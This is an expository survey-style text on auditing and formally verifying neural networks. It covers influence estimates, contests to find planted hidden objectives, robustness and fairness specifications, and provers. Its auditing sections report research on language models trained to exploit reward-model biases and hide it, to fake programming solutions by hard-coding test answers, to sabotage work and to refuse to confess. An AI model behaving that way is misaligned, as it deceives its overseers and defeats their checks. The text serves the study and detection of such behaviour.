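A very simple model might predict the average default rate of 1,000 past customers with seasonal earnings. The records show 300 defaults, so it predicts 0.30. If 100 of these were really late payments, removing any one of them would lower the prediction by an estimated 0.0007, which nobody would notice. Removing all 100 would lower it to 200/900, or 0.22, while adding up the separate estimates gives 0.23. A bias spread over many examples can therefore have a large effect even though no single example does. An engineer would have to examine the influential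 loans as a group and notice that the mislabeled ones all came from one branch.

The calculation requires a lot of computation for large models. With a billion weights, *H* has 10¹⁸ entries, so current methods approximate it or compare compressed versions of the gradients ∇*L*. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used such an approximation on language models with up to 52 billion weights. The results identify examples, but people must still work out which attribute of those examples mattered. If a student model had picked up a preference for owls from lists of numbers written by a teacher model, a perfect attribution method would return those lists. They might lead an investigator to the teacher model, but they would not reveal that the preference was for owls.

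### How often auditors find a planted bias

Nobody has a full list of what an ordinary model has learned, so researchers measure how well a search works by planting an attribute in a model and asking others to find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic held such a contest. They trained a language model to believe 52 false claims about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites the claim that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate. The model learned to exploit these supposed preferences, and further training taught it to hide that it was doing so.

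*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the contest's four teams found the hidden objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. But *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that the losing team could only send the model questions, whereas a winning team had the model's weights as well as the data. Because the only losing team lacked both, the contest cannot show how much the training data alone contributed.

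Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports a later test in which an AI agent attempted the same contest. The agent could interview the model, search its training data by meaning and examine its internal activity, and it succeeded in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, and the success rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many of them and pooled the findings. Both the data search and the internal tools were key to winning. Access to training data therefore probably helps a good deal, at least when the data contain documents that describe the bias in words, but a single agent with that access still usually failed.

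*Diff Mining* looks for words that a model's additional training has made more likely. Its lists for the Marks model include "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language mentioned in another of the 52 claims. One claim was that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a colour, and colour words appeared when the researchers ran the search on Spanish or multilingual text. The choice of text limits what such a search can find, and an auditor with no reason to think of Spanish may not try it.

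Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them all not to confess. An AI auditor could question each model and make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On the hardest type of model, the auditor's average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

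Tools that examined internal activity did worse overall than the best conversational tools, though they occasionally helped a lot. For one model that was hostile to AI regulation, the auditor succeeded in 8 of 16 runs when it could see which internal features were active, up from 1 without that information. The auditor found relevant evidence more easily than it thought of the right hypothesis. Another model had a hidden habit of faking solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The same tool showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor usually asked general questions about puzzles and missed the habit.

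The task is hard even with a full list of attributes. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. The hidden rule used between one and four of the fields. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the rule used one field and the model had not been trained to explain its decisions, the auditor was right 94% of the time without any tool for inspecting the model's internals. With four fields, every method scored between 57% and 61%, and always giving the more common answer could have scored up to 60%.

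The most helpful internal tools measured how strongly the output responded to each field. They improved accuracy by three to five percentage points on average across all rules. They were better at identifying which fields mattered than at recovering the exact rule. Several popular alternatives, including sparse autoencoders, which try to split a network's activity into meaningful features, gave no reliable benefit. The bank's problem is harder in one respect, because seasonal earnings are not among its named fields.

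Success also depends on which bias someone planted, and how. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 163 medical language models they had trained to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. Their AI auditor started with ten answers that showed the bias. It recovered the racial bias best and the age bias worst. Access to the models' internal activity helped with race, but one internal tool, meant to make the model more honest, worsened the results for age. Auditors did best with models that mentioned the bias when reasoning aloud, and the training method affected how visible the bias was. These success rates may therefore not carry over to a bias that a model acquired by accident.

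In most of these experiments, the auditor also knew there was something to find. When an auditor doesn't know this, running a search many times and reporting anything that turns up is unreliable. If a single run raises a false alarm 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent runs is 64%. *Distill to Detect* (2026) rejects this practice for that reason and instead counts how many separate runs arrive at the same bias. In an easier blind test that Anthropic reported in January 2026, a human auditor working with an AI agent identified all three models that sabotaged work without hiding it and cleared both ordinary models.

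An auditor can sometimes make up for less access to a model's internals by asking the model more questions. Goyal and colleagues found that the number of questions and the auditor's computing power mattered most when estimating how differently a model treats two known groups. But internal access was decisive for detecting that a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another.

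### Proving which part of a network produces an answer

The internal searches so far rest on samples and estimates. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use formal verification to make one kind of finding exact. A circuit is a part of a network that researchers think is responsible for some behaviour. To test one, they fix everything outside it at constant values, such as zero, and check whether the output stays about the same. Hadad and colleagues prove that it does for every input in a region *Z*:

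for every *z* in *Z*: ‖*f*_C(*z*) − *f*_G(*z*)‖ ≤ *δ*.

Here *f*_G is the whole network, *f*_C is the network with only the circuit active, and *δ* is the largest permitted difference between their outputs. *Z* consists of small regions around chosen images. The researchers join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and a standard verification tool searches for an input on which the two outputs differ by more than *δ*. Starting from the whole network, they remove one component at a time and leave it out if the proof still succeeds.

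They compared these circuits with ones that they had checked only on sample images.

| Images | Sample-checked circuits that stayed within *δ* throughout the region | Average time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 2,971 seconds |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 991 seconds |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 612 seconds |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 180 seconds |

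All the proved circuits met the condition by construction and were only slightly larger. The sampling method took less than a third of a second on average. The networks are small ones from verification research, and current provers cannot handle the largest models in this way.

The theorem concerns numbers in the network and contains no term for a concept such as "ruler" or "outline of a star". The network described earlier, for example, learned to tell stars from moons by their position. In a small region around each training picture, the star keeps both its position and its shape. A circuit proved for those regions would therefore fit the label "detects stars by their outline" as well as the correct label, "detects stars by their position". To choose between them, someone would have to test the circuit on pictures in which a star appears in a moon's usual place.

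A circuit can mislead an auditor even when none of its components can be removed. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, whose output always equals *x*₂. One component computes *x*₂ directly and is a faithful circuit by itself. Two other components compute *x*₁ and "*x*₁ or *x*₂ but not both". Combining their outputs by the same "one but not both" rule also gives *x*₂ in every case, and neither component can be removed from this second circuit. The output never depends on *x*₁, because its two uses cancel out. But if *x*₁ were an applicant's gender, an auditor who found the second circuit could wrongly report that the model's decisions depend on gender.

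### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds nothing is evidence only against the attributes it could have found. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden bias, and uses a search that never raises a false alarm. If the search finds such biases 58% of the time, like the best tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tested, an empty result lowers the probability to 30%. If it finds them 22% of the time, the average for their hardest models, an empty result lowers the probability only to 44%.

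Those detection rates apply to 14 planted behaviours. Nobody knows the rate for attributes that entered a bank's data by accident, because measuring it would require a full list of those attributes. Repeating the search helps less than it would if the runs were independent, because a second run with the same test cases and list of suspected attributes will tend to miss the same things. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can also plant some behaviours that no efficient search can detect.

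## Writing the property and choosing the inputs it covers

An engineer who wants a proof must write a specification, in which P describes the inputs it covers and Q the condition the outputs must meet. Unlisted attributes do more damage at this step than at any other, because a formula can only constrain the model's inputs, its outputs, and anything the engineer can define in terms of them. The bank can write "income of at least 30,000" because income is a column, but it cannot write a condition on seasonal earnings until someone suspects that they matter and works out how to calculate them from account balances. A prover will not report the omission, since it checks only the formula it receives.

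### Five measurements and a street scene

Engineers could write precise properties for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Its neural networks take five measurements of the distance to another aircraft, the angles between the two and their speeds. They return one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. *Reluplex* (2017) used a prototype of the system as the case study for an early verification program of the same name, and *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes that prototype as 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. The engineers could translate each phrase of their nine properties into intervals on the measurements. For instance, "directly ahead" becomes a narrow range of angles around zero.

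The five measurements are also the network's only inputs, so any odd behavior it learned in training can depend only on them. A proof that holds for every value in the chosen intervals therefore covers that behavior too.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. A formula can refer to one of them, such as the red value of the pixel in row 40, column 112, but no fixed set of pixels identifies a pedestrian, who can appear anywhere in the picture, at any size and in any clothes. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, judge it very hard, and perhaps impossible, to write a formal specification for a task that imitates human perception.

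The engineer has no definition of "pedestrian" for Q and no definition of a realistic image for P. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "data manifold" for the inputs that a network will actually receive, and they see no reason to require any particular behaviour outside it.

Letting P cover every possible image does not solve the problem of the missing definition, because most arrays of pixel values look like static and have no right answer. Requiring only consistency also fails. Suppose a property requires the same answer for any two images that differ by at most some small amount *ε* in every pixel. A series of such changes can turn any image into any other, and the answer must stay the same at each step, so only a model that gives every image the same answer satisfies the property. Researchers therefore use weaker versions, which they call global robustness. Some require only that the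 output scores stay similar, and others allow the answer to change where the model's confidence was already low.

Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behavior of the whole vehicle instead. For example, an emergency-braking system must keep a moving car more than some minimum distance from every obstacle. Engineers can define distance and motion exactly. To prove the requirement, however, they need a model of the environment that specifies which images the camera will deliver in each situation. They don't have this model, since building it would again require defining a realistic image. Seshia and colleagues have derived constraints on a network's inputs from such requirements, but they regard these constraints as a guide for finding counterexamples, not as a specification for the network.

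### Labelled examples as the specification

The usual way round the problem is local robustness, which requires no definition of a pedestrian. Take a reference input *x*₀ with label *c*, a radius *ε*, and a network that gives each class *j* a score *F*ⱼ and answers with the highest. The network is locally robust at *x*₀ if

for every *x*: if ‖*x* − *x*₀‖∞ ≤ *ε*, then *F*_c(*x*) > *F*ⱼ(*x*) for every other class *j*.

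‖*x* − *x*₀‖∞ is the largest change in any single input value, so the property covers all images in which no pixel value changes by more than *ε*. For a network that outputs numbers instead of classes, the output must change by no more than a second limit, *δ*.

Interest in local robustness began when researchers discovered that changes too small for a person to see could alter the answers of very accurate image classifiers. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) explain in *The CAISAR Platform* that the property has remained central because engineers often cannot specify what a model should do with images or text, whereas local robustness is well defined for any input.

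*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2022) calls this use of labelled examples "data as specification". Any bias in the data also enters the specification. Suppose again that one branch of the bank recorded late payments as defaults. Local robustness around the customers who paid late then requires the model to predict "default" for them and for everyone very similar to them. A model that correctly predicted "no default" for these customers would fail, and the prover would report its correct predictions as counterexamples.

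Some definitions replace the label with the model's own prediction at *x*₀. That keeps wrong labels out of the formula, but a model that is wrong at *x*₀ then passes if it makes the same wrong prediction throughout the region.

The choice of examples matters as much as their labels. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verification programs. For one set of problems, the designers picked three German test images for each of three traffic-sign recognition networks and five radii for each image, which gives 45 properties. One of the networks recognises 96.5% of German signs, but 88.2% of Belgian signs and 81.5% of Chinese ones, counting only types of sign that also occur in the German data. Proofs about small regions around German images would not reveal that drop.

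### How much unseen data the regions cover

Geng and colleagues studied MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. They found that 0% of the test images fell inside the regions around training images in which the network's answer could be verified.

Even two images of the same digit were always much further apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. The distance between two images is the difference at the pixel where they differ most. If two people write a 1 and one stroke lies slightly to the left of the other, some pixel will be nearly white in one image and nearly black in the other, so the distance will be close to 1.

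A larger radius does not help. For one training image of a 1, Geng and colleagues found a picture at a distance of 0.2 that the network classified as an 8, so no proof could cover that radius around the image. At a radius of 0.5, the specification contradicts itself. A uniformly grey picture, with every pixel at 0.5, lies within 0.5 of every image in the collection, so the specification would require the network to classify it as both a 1 and an 8.

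In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) report the same difficulty in a practical project. They placed a small robot car at various positions on a track of Lego road plates, took 385 pictures with its camera, and marked the centre of the path in each. They trained a network with 234,136 parameters to find that centre, and shrank the pictures to 112 by 112 grey pixels to make verification easier. They tried to prove only local robustness, meaning that a slight change to a picture should move the predicted centre only slightly.

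Bukhari and colleagues did not obtain a useful proof. Several verification programs could not handle the network or returned no verdict. Another gave bounds on the output. When each pixel could change by 0.001, the bounds put the horizontal position of the centre between 9 and 107 on a scale of 112, and at 0.01 they allowed it to be anywhere in the picture. The researchers take this as a sign that the network was sensitive to small changes, although such bounds can also be wider than the network's true range.

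Better software would have fixed only part of the problem. Bukhari and colleagues note that, except for simple tasks with few inputs such as ACAS Xu, engineers can usually verify properties only around data points they already have. Even if every verification had succeeded, the results would have covered only 385 small regions, with no real guarantee for a new picture of the track. Bukhari and colleagues suggest also marking the left and right edges of the track. A property could then require the predicted centre to lie between the edges, which people know to be true of tracks in general.

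### A robust model that reads only the hospital marker

Local robustness can also hold everywhere in the data while the model ignores the disease it should detect. Suppose that a model for diagnosing pneumonia computes the score

*s* = *a* + 2*m*

and answers "ill" when *s* is above 0. Here *a* measures the signs of disease in the lungs, from −1 (none) to 1 (severe), and *m* is a hospital marker, which is 1 for one hospital and −1 for the other.

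If both inputs for a patient with *a* = 0.8 and *m* = 1 can move by up to 0.1, the lowest possible score is 0.7 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.5, so the answer is always "ill" and the model is locally robust there. But the marker alone decides every answer, because the score *s* is never below 1 at the first hospital and never above −1 at the second.

The same proof succeeds for every patient. A patient at the first hospital who has no signs of disease (*a* = −1) scores at least 0.7 throughout the region, so the model is robustly wrong about this patient. If the specification uses the model's own answer in place of the label, this patient counts as a success.

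A sound model would do worse on this measure. If *s* = *a*, a patient with *a* = 0.05 moves from "ill" to "healthy" when *a* falls by 0.1, so local robustness fails for that patient. If *a* is evenly spread between −1 and 1, it fails for about 10% of patients. A developer who chose the model with the higher share of proved cases would choose the one that uses only the marker, because its share is 100% and the sound model's is about 90%.

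Another property exposes the fault at once:

for every *a* from −1 to 1, the answer for (*a*, 1) equals the answer for (*a*, −1).

At *a* = 0 the scores are 2 and −2, so the model classifies the same patient as ill at one hospital and healthy at the other. All other values of *a* are counterexamples too. Unlike local robustness around a fixed input, the property compares two runs of the model. Researchers call such requirements relational properties or hyperproperties, and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) treats global robustness as one of them.

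To write this property, someone has to know about *m* and how to express it in terms of the model's inputs. In the toy model *m* is itself an input, but in a chest X-ray the inputs are pixels, and the marker might be a metal token near one shoulder. An engineer who knew about the token could define an operation *T* that pastes it into an image, and require the model to give the same answer for *x* and *T*(*x*). To define *T*, the engineer would have to know what the token looks like, where it can lie and what would be visible without it.

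Nobody can yet write *T* for the traces of photoacoustic machines that Bender and colleagues studied, or for whatever features of an X-ray let networks predict race.

An engineer can sometimes cover an unknown attribute by making P broader. If P allowed any change within any small patch of the image, it would cover adding or removing a token. It would also cover painting over a small tumour, which should change the answer. To exclude the tumour but keep the token, the engineer again needs a definition of one or the other.

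### Specifications taken from the model or its data

Since people cannot write these definitions, several groups have tried to extract them automatically. For each digit, Geng and colleagues record which of the network's neurons are on for at least 99% of the training images of that digit, and which are off for at least 99%. This list is called an activation pattern. P then covers every input that produces the pattern, however far that input is from any training image, and Q requires the network to answer with that digit.

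For the digit 1, a prover confirmed the property for the whole input space. The pattern covered 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84%), while regions around training images covered 0%. When Geng and colleagues kept only the neurons that behaved the same way for every training image, the resulting pattern covered 1,124 of the test images (99%). But eight images of other digits also matched this pattern, and the property no longer held. They describe the 99% pattern as, to some extent, a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1.

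The approach also extends to ACAS Xu, where experts can write individual rules but nobody could write out by hand the irregular region where the right advice is "weak left". *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of covering this region for a head-on encounter. Local robustness around three reference points covered 4.23% of it. A pattern learned from points throughout the region covered 26.36%, and removing from the pattern the neurons that the proof did not need raised this to 32.43%.

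This definition covers more inputs, but it comes from the model itself. Suppose that the hospital-marker model has one hidden neuron, which computes *a* + 2*m* and is on when the result is positive, and that all the ill patients in the training data came from the first hospital. The pattern for "ill" is then that this neuron is on. A prover will confirm that every input with this pattern gets the answer "ill". The pattern covers every ill patient in the data, but also every healthy person who will ever have a scan at that hospital. The proof shows that the model's answers match its internal categories, whether or not those categories track the disease.

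Patterns can still help find possible labelling errors in the data. Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled 7 that matches their pattern for a 1, and a person might well read it as a 1. Mismatches like this are worth checking.

Rules can also come from the labelled data alone. In *AutoSpec*, Jin, Liao and colleagues (2024) fit a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the cases by whether an input is above or below a threshold. Each final branch gives a set of input ranges and an expected output, which together form a property that existing provers can check. They tested the rules on held-out data and, in one task, compared them with rules written by experts.

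| Task | Inputs | Source of rules | Test cases covered | Covered cases that fit the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points on spirals | 2 | AutoSpec | 100% | 99.3% |
| Mobile network speed | 4 | Experts | 41.5% | 89.6% |
| Mobile network speed | 4 | AutoSpec | over 99.9% | 71.9% |
| Detecting network intrusions | 78 | AutoSpec | 100% | over 99.9% |
| Steering 5G radio beams | 4,096 | AutoSpec | 100% | 43.2% |

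The experts wrote simple rules, for example that a steadily rising speed should keep rising. These rules covered less than half of the cases but were right more often. The experts could not write any rules for the tasks with 78 and 4,096 inputs. In the largest task, AutoSpec's rules contradicted the true label in more than half of the test cases, so a perfect model would have violated them that often.

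Jin and colleagues attach a statistical guarantee to each rule. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a rule's true accuracy is at most about 0.55 percentage points below its measured accuracy. But they calculate accuracy over all the examples, including those the rule does not cover, so a rule that covers ten of the 50,000 examples and is wrong about all ten has a measured accuracy of 99.98%. The guarantee also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the examples.

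Checking a model against rules of this kind can reveal where it departs from its data. When Jin and colleagues checked a small network for predicting mobile speeds, they found a case in which it predicted a sharp fall after speeds had risen steadily. However, they had generated the rules from the same dataset they used to train the network. If illness and the hospital marker coincide in a dataset, a decision tree may well produce the rule "if *m* is above 0, ill", which the flawed model satisfies and a model that relies on the lungs violates.

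Generated rules have one advantage over activation patterns: people can read them. A doctor who saw a diagnosis depend on a column called "hospital" would probably object, and that objection would add knowledge that the data lack. The doctor would recognise much less if the inputs were pixels or 4,096 unnamed signal values.

### Learned models of realistic change

Another proposal is to define the property over a description of the scene instead of over pixels. Seshia and colleagues define semantic robustness using a description *s*, which might list the cars, pedestrians and lighting in a scene, and a procedure *R* that turns the description into an image. If two descriptions *s* and *s*′ are similar, the network should produce similar outputs for *R*(*s*) and *R*(*s*′). A formula can then refer to a pedestrian in the description.

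In practice, *R* is often another neural network, trained on examples to produce images. In one set of problems in the 2026 verification competition, a generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image. A second network estimates the distance from that image. The property requires the estimate to stay close to the distance given to the generator. The combined network has only five inputs, the same number as ACAS Xu, and one of them, the distance, is a physical quantity that an engineer understands.

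Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, places a generative network inside the specification to represent real-world shifts. In outline, a network *G* takes an image *x*₀ and a few numbers *z* that control the change, and the property is

for every *z* in the chosen range, the model gives the same answer for *G*(*x*₀, *z*) as for *x*₀.

*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies a related method to driving, covering brightness changes of up to 0.2 and motion blur. These are more realistic than independent changes to each pixel. But people had to think of brightness and blur first, and the proof covers only images that the generative network can produce. If the network's training images contained no snow, the proof is unlikely to cover snow. Similarly, if the metal token and pneumonia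 always occurred together in the training scans, a generator trained on those scans may never produce one without the other.

Generative networks can still add information that the diagnostic model's data do not make explicit. Suppose the developers know which hospital each scan came from, but not how scans differ between hospitals. They could train a network to convert scans from one hospital into the style of the other, and then require the same diagnosis before and after conversion. This would test for the metal token even if nobody had noticed it, because the hospital labels determine which images the network is trained to contrast. Robey trained similar conversion networks for another purpose, on collections that include tissue slides from several hospitals.

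Hospitals also differ in their patients, which weakens this approach. If one hospital has far more pneumonia cases, the conversion may add signs of pneumonia along with the token, and a good model should then change its answer. The developers would have to balance the two sets of scans by disease, or have radiologists check the converted images. They also could not train the conversion if someone had deleted the hospital names.

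### Languages that can express more

Even an engineer who knows about the hospital marker needs a formal language to describe it to a prover. The standard format for verification problems is VNN-LIB. Its first version could refer to only one run of one network, and it was extremely verbose. Cordeiro and colleagues note that local robustness for one small image takes a single line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines in that version.

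*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out the foundations of a new version that allows several networks, or several copies of the same one. To check the marker property, an engineer declares the network and a copy of it, then asks for a pair of inputs with the same *a*, but with *m* = 1 for the first network and *m* = −1 for the second, that produce different answers. If the prover shows that no such pair exists, the property holds. Users of the first version had to merge the two copies into a single larger network, so they verified a different file from the one they deployed.

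VNN-LIB 2.0 also lets a property refer to a network's hidden layers, so the property could use attributes that a search has found. Pahde and colleagues, for instance, found a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponded to rulers in skin photographs. "Contains a ruler" has no simple formula in pixels, but the score along that direction can be written simply in terms of hidden neurons, so an engineer could restrict a property to images with a low ruler score. The property would be only as good as the score, which the researchers derived from examples that people had already recognised as rulers.

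The new version spread quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that every problem set in the main track of the 2026 competition was available in it, and that the competing programs could handle most of them.

CAISAR, the platform that Alberti and colleagues describe, lets users write properties at a higher level, such as a property over two different networks or over every row of a data file, and translates them for nine verification programs. Software often rescales inputs before they reach the network, so a formula about the network's inputs may not mean what its author intended. If the bank divides income by 100,000 first, a change of 0.1 in the network's input means a change of 10,000 in income. CAISAR lets users include such steps in the specification to help avoid this error.

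These languages make it easier to write a property for someone who already knows what to check. But they contain no information about hospitals or borrowers, so an engineer who has never heard of the marker still wouldn't know to write a property about it.

### Rules that come from outside the data

The properties that do add knowledge usually come from people who understand the subject. For example, one set of competition problems concerns networks that predict the state of an electricity grid. The properties to be proved come from physics and engineering limits, so a bias in the training data cannot alter them. One is that the power entering or leaving each junction must match the flows on the lines connected to it. The network's predictions satisfy such constraints only approximately, so the task is to prove that the worst violation stays within a tolerance.

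Lending has rules of this kind too. In an example from Seshia and colleagues, if two applicants differ only in income and the lower earner gets a loan, the higher earner should get it too. The bank can know it wants this rule without having accurate repayment records. Many fairness properties also compare two applicants who differ only in one attribute, such as gender.

But "otherwise equal" can refer only to the columns the model receives. Suppose the prover raises an applicant's recorded salary but leaves the monthly account balances as they were, so the extra money never appears in the account. A model that has learned to recognise seasonal earnings from a mismatch between salary and balances might then reject the application, and the prover would report a violation. To decide whether that applicant is realistic or an artefact of the formula, the bank would have to know how salary and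 balances are related, including for the seasonal workers it has not thought of.

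## Proving fairness for known and unknown groups

A bank does not need accurate repayment records to know that it wants its model to treat men and women alike, but it does have to choose what "alike" means. Individual fairness compares people. For a model *f* and a protected attribute such as gender, race or age, it requires that

for every *x* and *x*′ that differ only in the protected attribute, *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′).

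Group fairness compares rates across groups. Its simplest version, demographic parity, requires the model to approve roughly the same share of each group. Verification tools can prove properties like this about a trained model if the data record the attribute that defines the groups.

### Comparing each applicant with an altered copy

Individual fairness must hold for every possible applicant, not just for inputs close to one known customer, as in local robustness. A prover therefore has to compare two copies of the network over the whole range of inputs. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) made this practical for small networks by dividing the inputs into many boxes, such as ages 80 to 89 combined with 51 to 60 working hours a week. Within one box, many neurons never switch on, so the tool can delete them without changing the network's output for that box and pass the smaller network to a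 constraint solver.

The researchers tried Fairify on 25 networks that predict people's income, their credit risk or whether they will accept a bank's offer. The solver alone, with 30 hours for each network, reached a verdict on only one. Fairify reached a verdict on 19 within 30 minutes each, and on three more when the researchers doubled the time limits and used smaller boxes. It found violations in all 22, partly because a single unfair pair refutes the property, while a proof has to succeed in every box. One such pair was two 89-year-olds who worked 59 hours a week and differed only in race. The property covers such applicants even though a bank might never meet them.

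Almost every network treats some inputs unfairly, so it is more useful to know how much of the input range is fair. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) illustrates its method with a small hiring network whose inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, gender, and 0 to 5 years of experience. That makes 30 pairs of otherwise identical men and women. The tool calculates the lowest and highest possible output for all the women and for all the men, but at first these ranges are too wide to show whether any pair is treated fairly. It then splits the applicants by interview score. For scores of 4 and 5, the ranges show that both members of every pair get the same answer, which proves 12 of the 30 pairs fair. Another split proves that the six pairs with a score of 3 are also fair.

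Kim and colleagues found counterexamples in all 32 networks they tested. Seven of the networks predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and the largest has 10,000 neurons. For each of these seven, their tool proved 97% to 98% of the inputs fair and the rest unfair in under two minutes, but these networks have only six input attributes. On twelve smaller networks that predict income from 13 attributes, the proved share ranged from 19% to 91%, and the rest remained undecided.

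These percentages are shares of the possible combinations of input values, not of people. One of the credit networks has more than 435 trillion possible inputs, while its dataset describes 1,000 customers. A network could be fair on 99% of the combinations and still treat many real customers unfairly if those customers fall in the other 1%.

FairNNV, part of the verification toolbox that Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe in *NNV3*, avoids this problem by certifying one person at a time. They tested it on two networks trained on Adult Census, a standard collection of US census records for predicting who earns more than $50,000. The small network has hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons, and the medium one has a single hidden layer of 50. In the first row of the table, only the sensitive attribute changes. In the other rows, the remaining inputs may also change by up to the stated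 amount.

| Change allowed in other inputs | Small network: people certified | Time per person | Medium network: people certified | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 0.78 s | 87% | 0.72 s |
| 0.01 | 87% | 0.89 s | 86% | 2.64 s |
| 0.05 | 69% | 2.17 s | 71% | 21.75 s |
| 0.10 | 22% | 5.53 s | 27% | 98.70 s |

The steep fall down the table partly reflects ordinary sensitivity near the decision boundary, which counts against a model under the stricter property even when there is no discrimination. Someone whose income prediction is close to the threshold can cross it after a small change in working hours, whatever their gender. A certificate for one person in the records also does not cover a new applicant outside the region around that person.

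Two projects from 2025 extend this work. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* deals with protected attributes that have many possible values. Once a solver has found an unfair pair, the method looks for the largest number of significantly different outcomes that people can receive when they differ only in protected attributes. *Correct-By-Construction* starts training from a network that already satisfies individual fairness and preserves the guarantee as the weights change. Fairify proved the starting networks fair over the whole input space for every dataset tested.

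### Why group fairness needs a description of the population

Suppose the bank's model approves everyone who works full-time and rejects everyone who works part-time. In one town, 20% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants work part-time, so the model approves 80% of each group. In another, 10% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants work part-time, so it approves 90% of the men and 60% of the women. The same model satisfies demographic parity in the first town but not in the second, because parity depends on who applies. Proving parity therefore requires information about the applicants, which the model's weights don't provide.

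Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, therefore give the prover a probability distribution over the inputs along with the network. The property to prove is

P(approved | disadvantaged group) / P(approved | advantaged group) ≥ *γ*,

where *γ* is often 0.8. The second town has a ratio of 0.67 and fails.

The algorithm divides the inputs into boxes and, for each box, tries to prove that the network approves everyone in it or rejects everyone in it. Adding up the probabilities of the boxes where the proof succeeds gives lower and upper bounds on each group's approval rate, and splitting the remaining boxes tightens those bounds. The algorithm can stop before the rates are exact. For example, if the rate for women lies between 0.58 and 0.62 and the rate for men between 0.88 and 0.91, the ratio is at most 0.62/0.88, or about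 0.70, which already disproves the property.

The algorithm took less than a minute on problems that FairSquare, an earlier verifier, could not solve in 15 minutes. But proving fairness is harder in principle than ordinary verification, because the prover must measure how much of the population receives each answer instead of looking for a single counterexample. Boetius and colleagues point out that this makes the problem #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Small networks are still manageable. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (2021) reports that a six-layer network trained on census data passed fairness checks for race, age and gender in less than seven seconds each.

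The population description can bring training-data bias into a proof that otherwise depends only on the network. If the bank estimates the distribution from its own files, which omit the people it turned away, the theorem will be about the customers it used to accept. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues observe in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that few verification frameworks can prove interesting properties of the data themselves, because unbiased data is hard to define formally.

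One way to avoid the dependence is to measure the model without reference to any population. In *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification*, Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues (2022) calculate the exact region of inputs that a network accepts for each of two groups. The volume in which the two regions differ measures how often group membership changes the answer, and calculating it requires no training data, test data or knowledge of who applies. A second measure weights each part of that volume by how common people with those inputs are, so it needs a distribution, which the researchers estimated from the datasets.

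The unweighted volume counts an 89-year-old with a 59-hour week as heavily as a typical applicant, but the two measures mostly agreed, with the same model scoring best on both in 11 of 16 trials. Changes to training, such as adding examples near points where flipping the protected attribute changed the answer, cut the measured unfairness by 65.4% on average, while AUC fell by less than 1%. The calculation scales poorly because dividing each of 11 continuous inputs into ten intervals produces 10¹¹ boxes to integrate over.

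Even with a perfect description of the population, the bank would have to choose which rates to equalise. Suppose half of one group and a fifth of another would repay a loan, and the model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups. It approves 50 out of 100 applicants from the first group, of whom 40 repay, and 32 out of 100 from the second, of whom 16 repay. The error rates are equal, but an approved applicant has an 80% chance of repaying in the first group and a 50% chance in the second. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, restates the theorem that several such criteria cannot all hold at once when the underlying rates differ. Any criterion that refers to who would repay also depends on the accuracy of the labels.

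### Stand-ins for a deleted column

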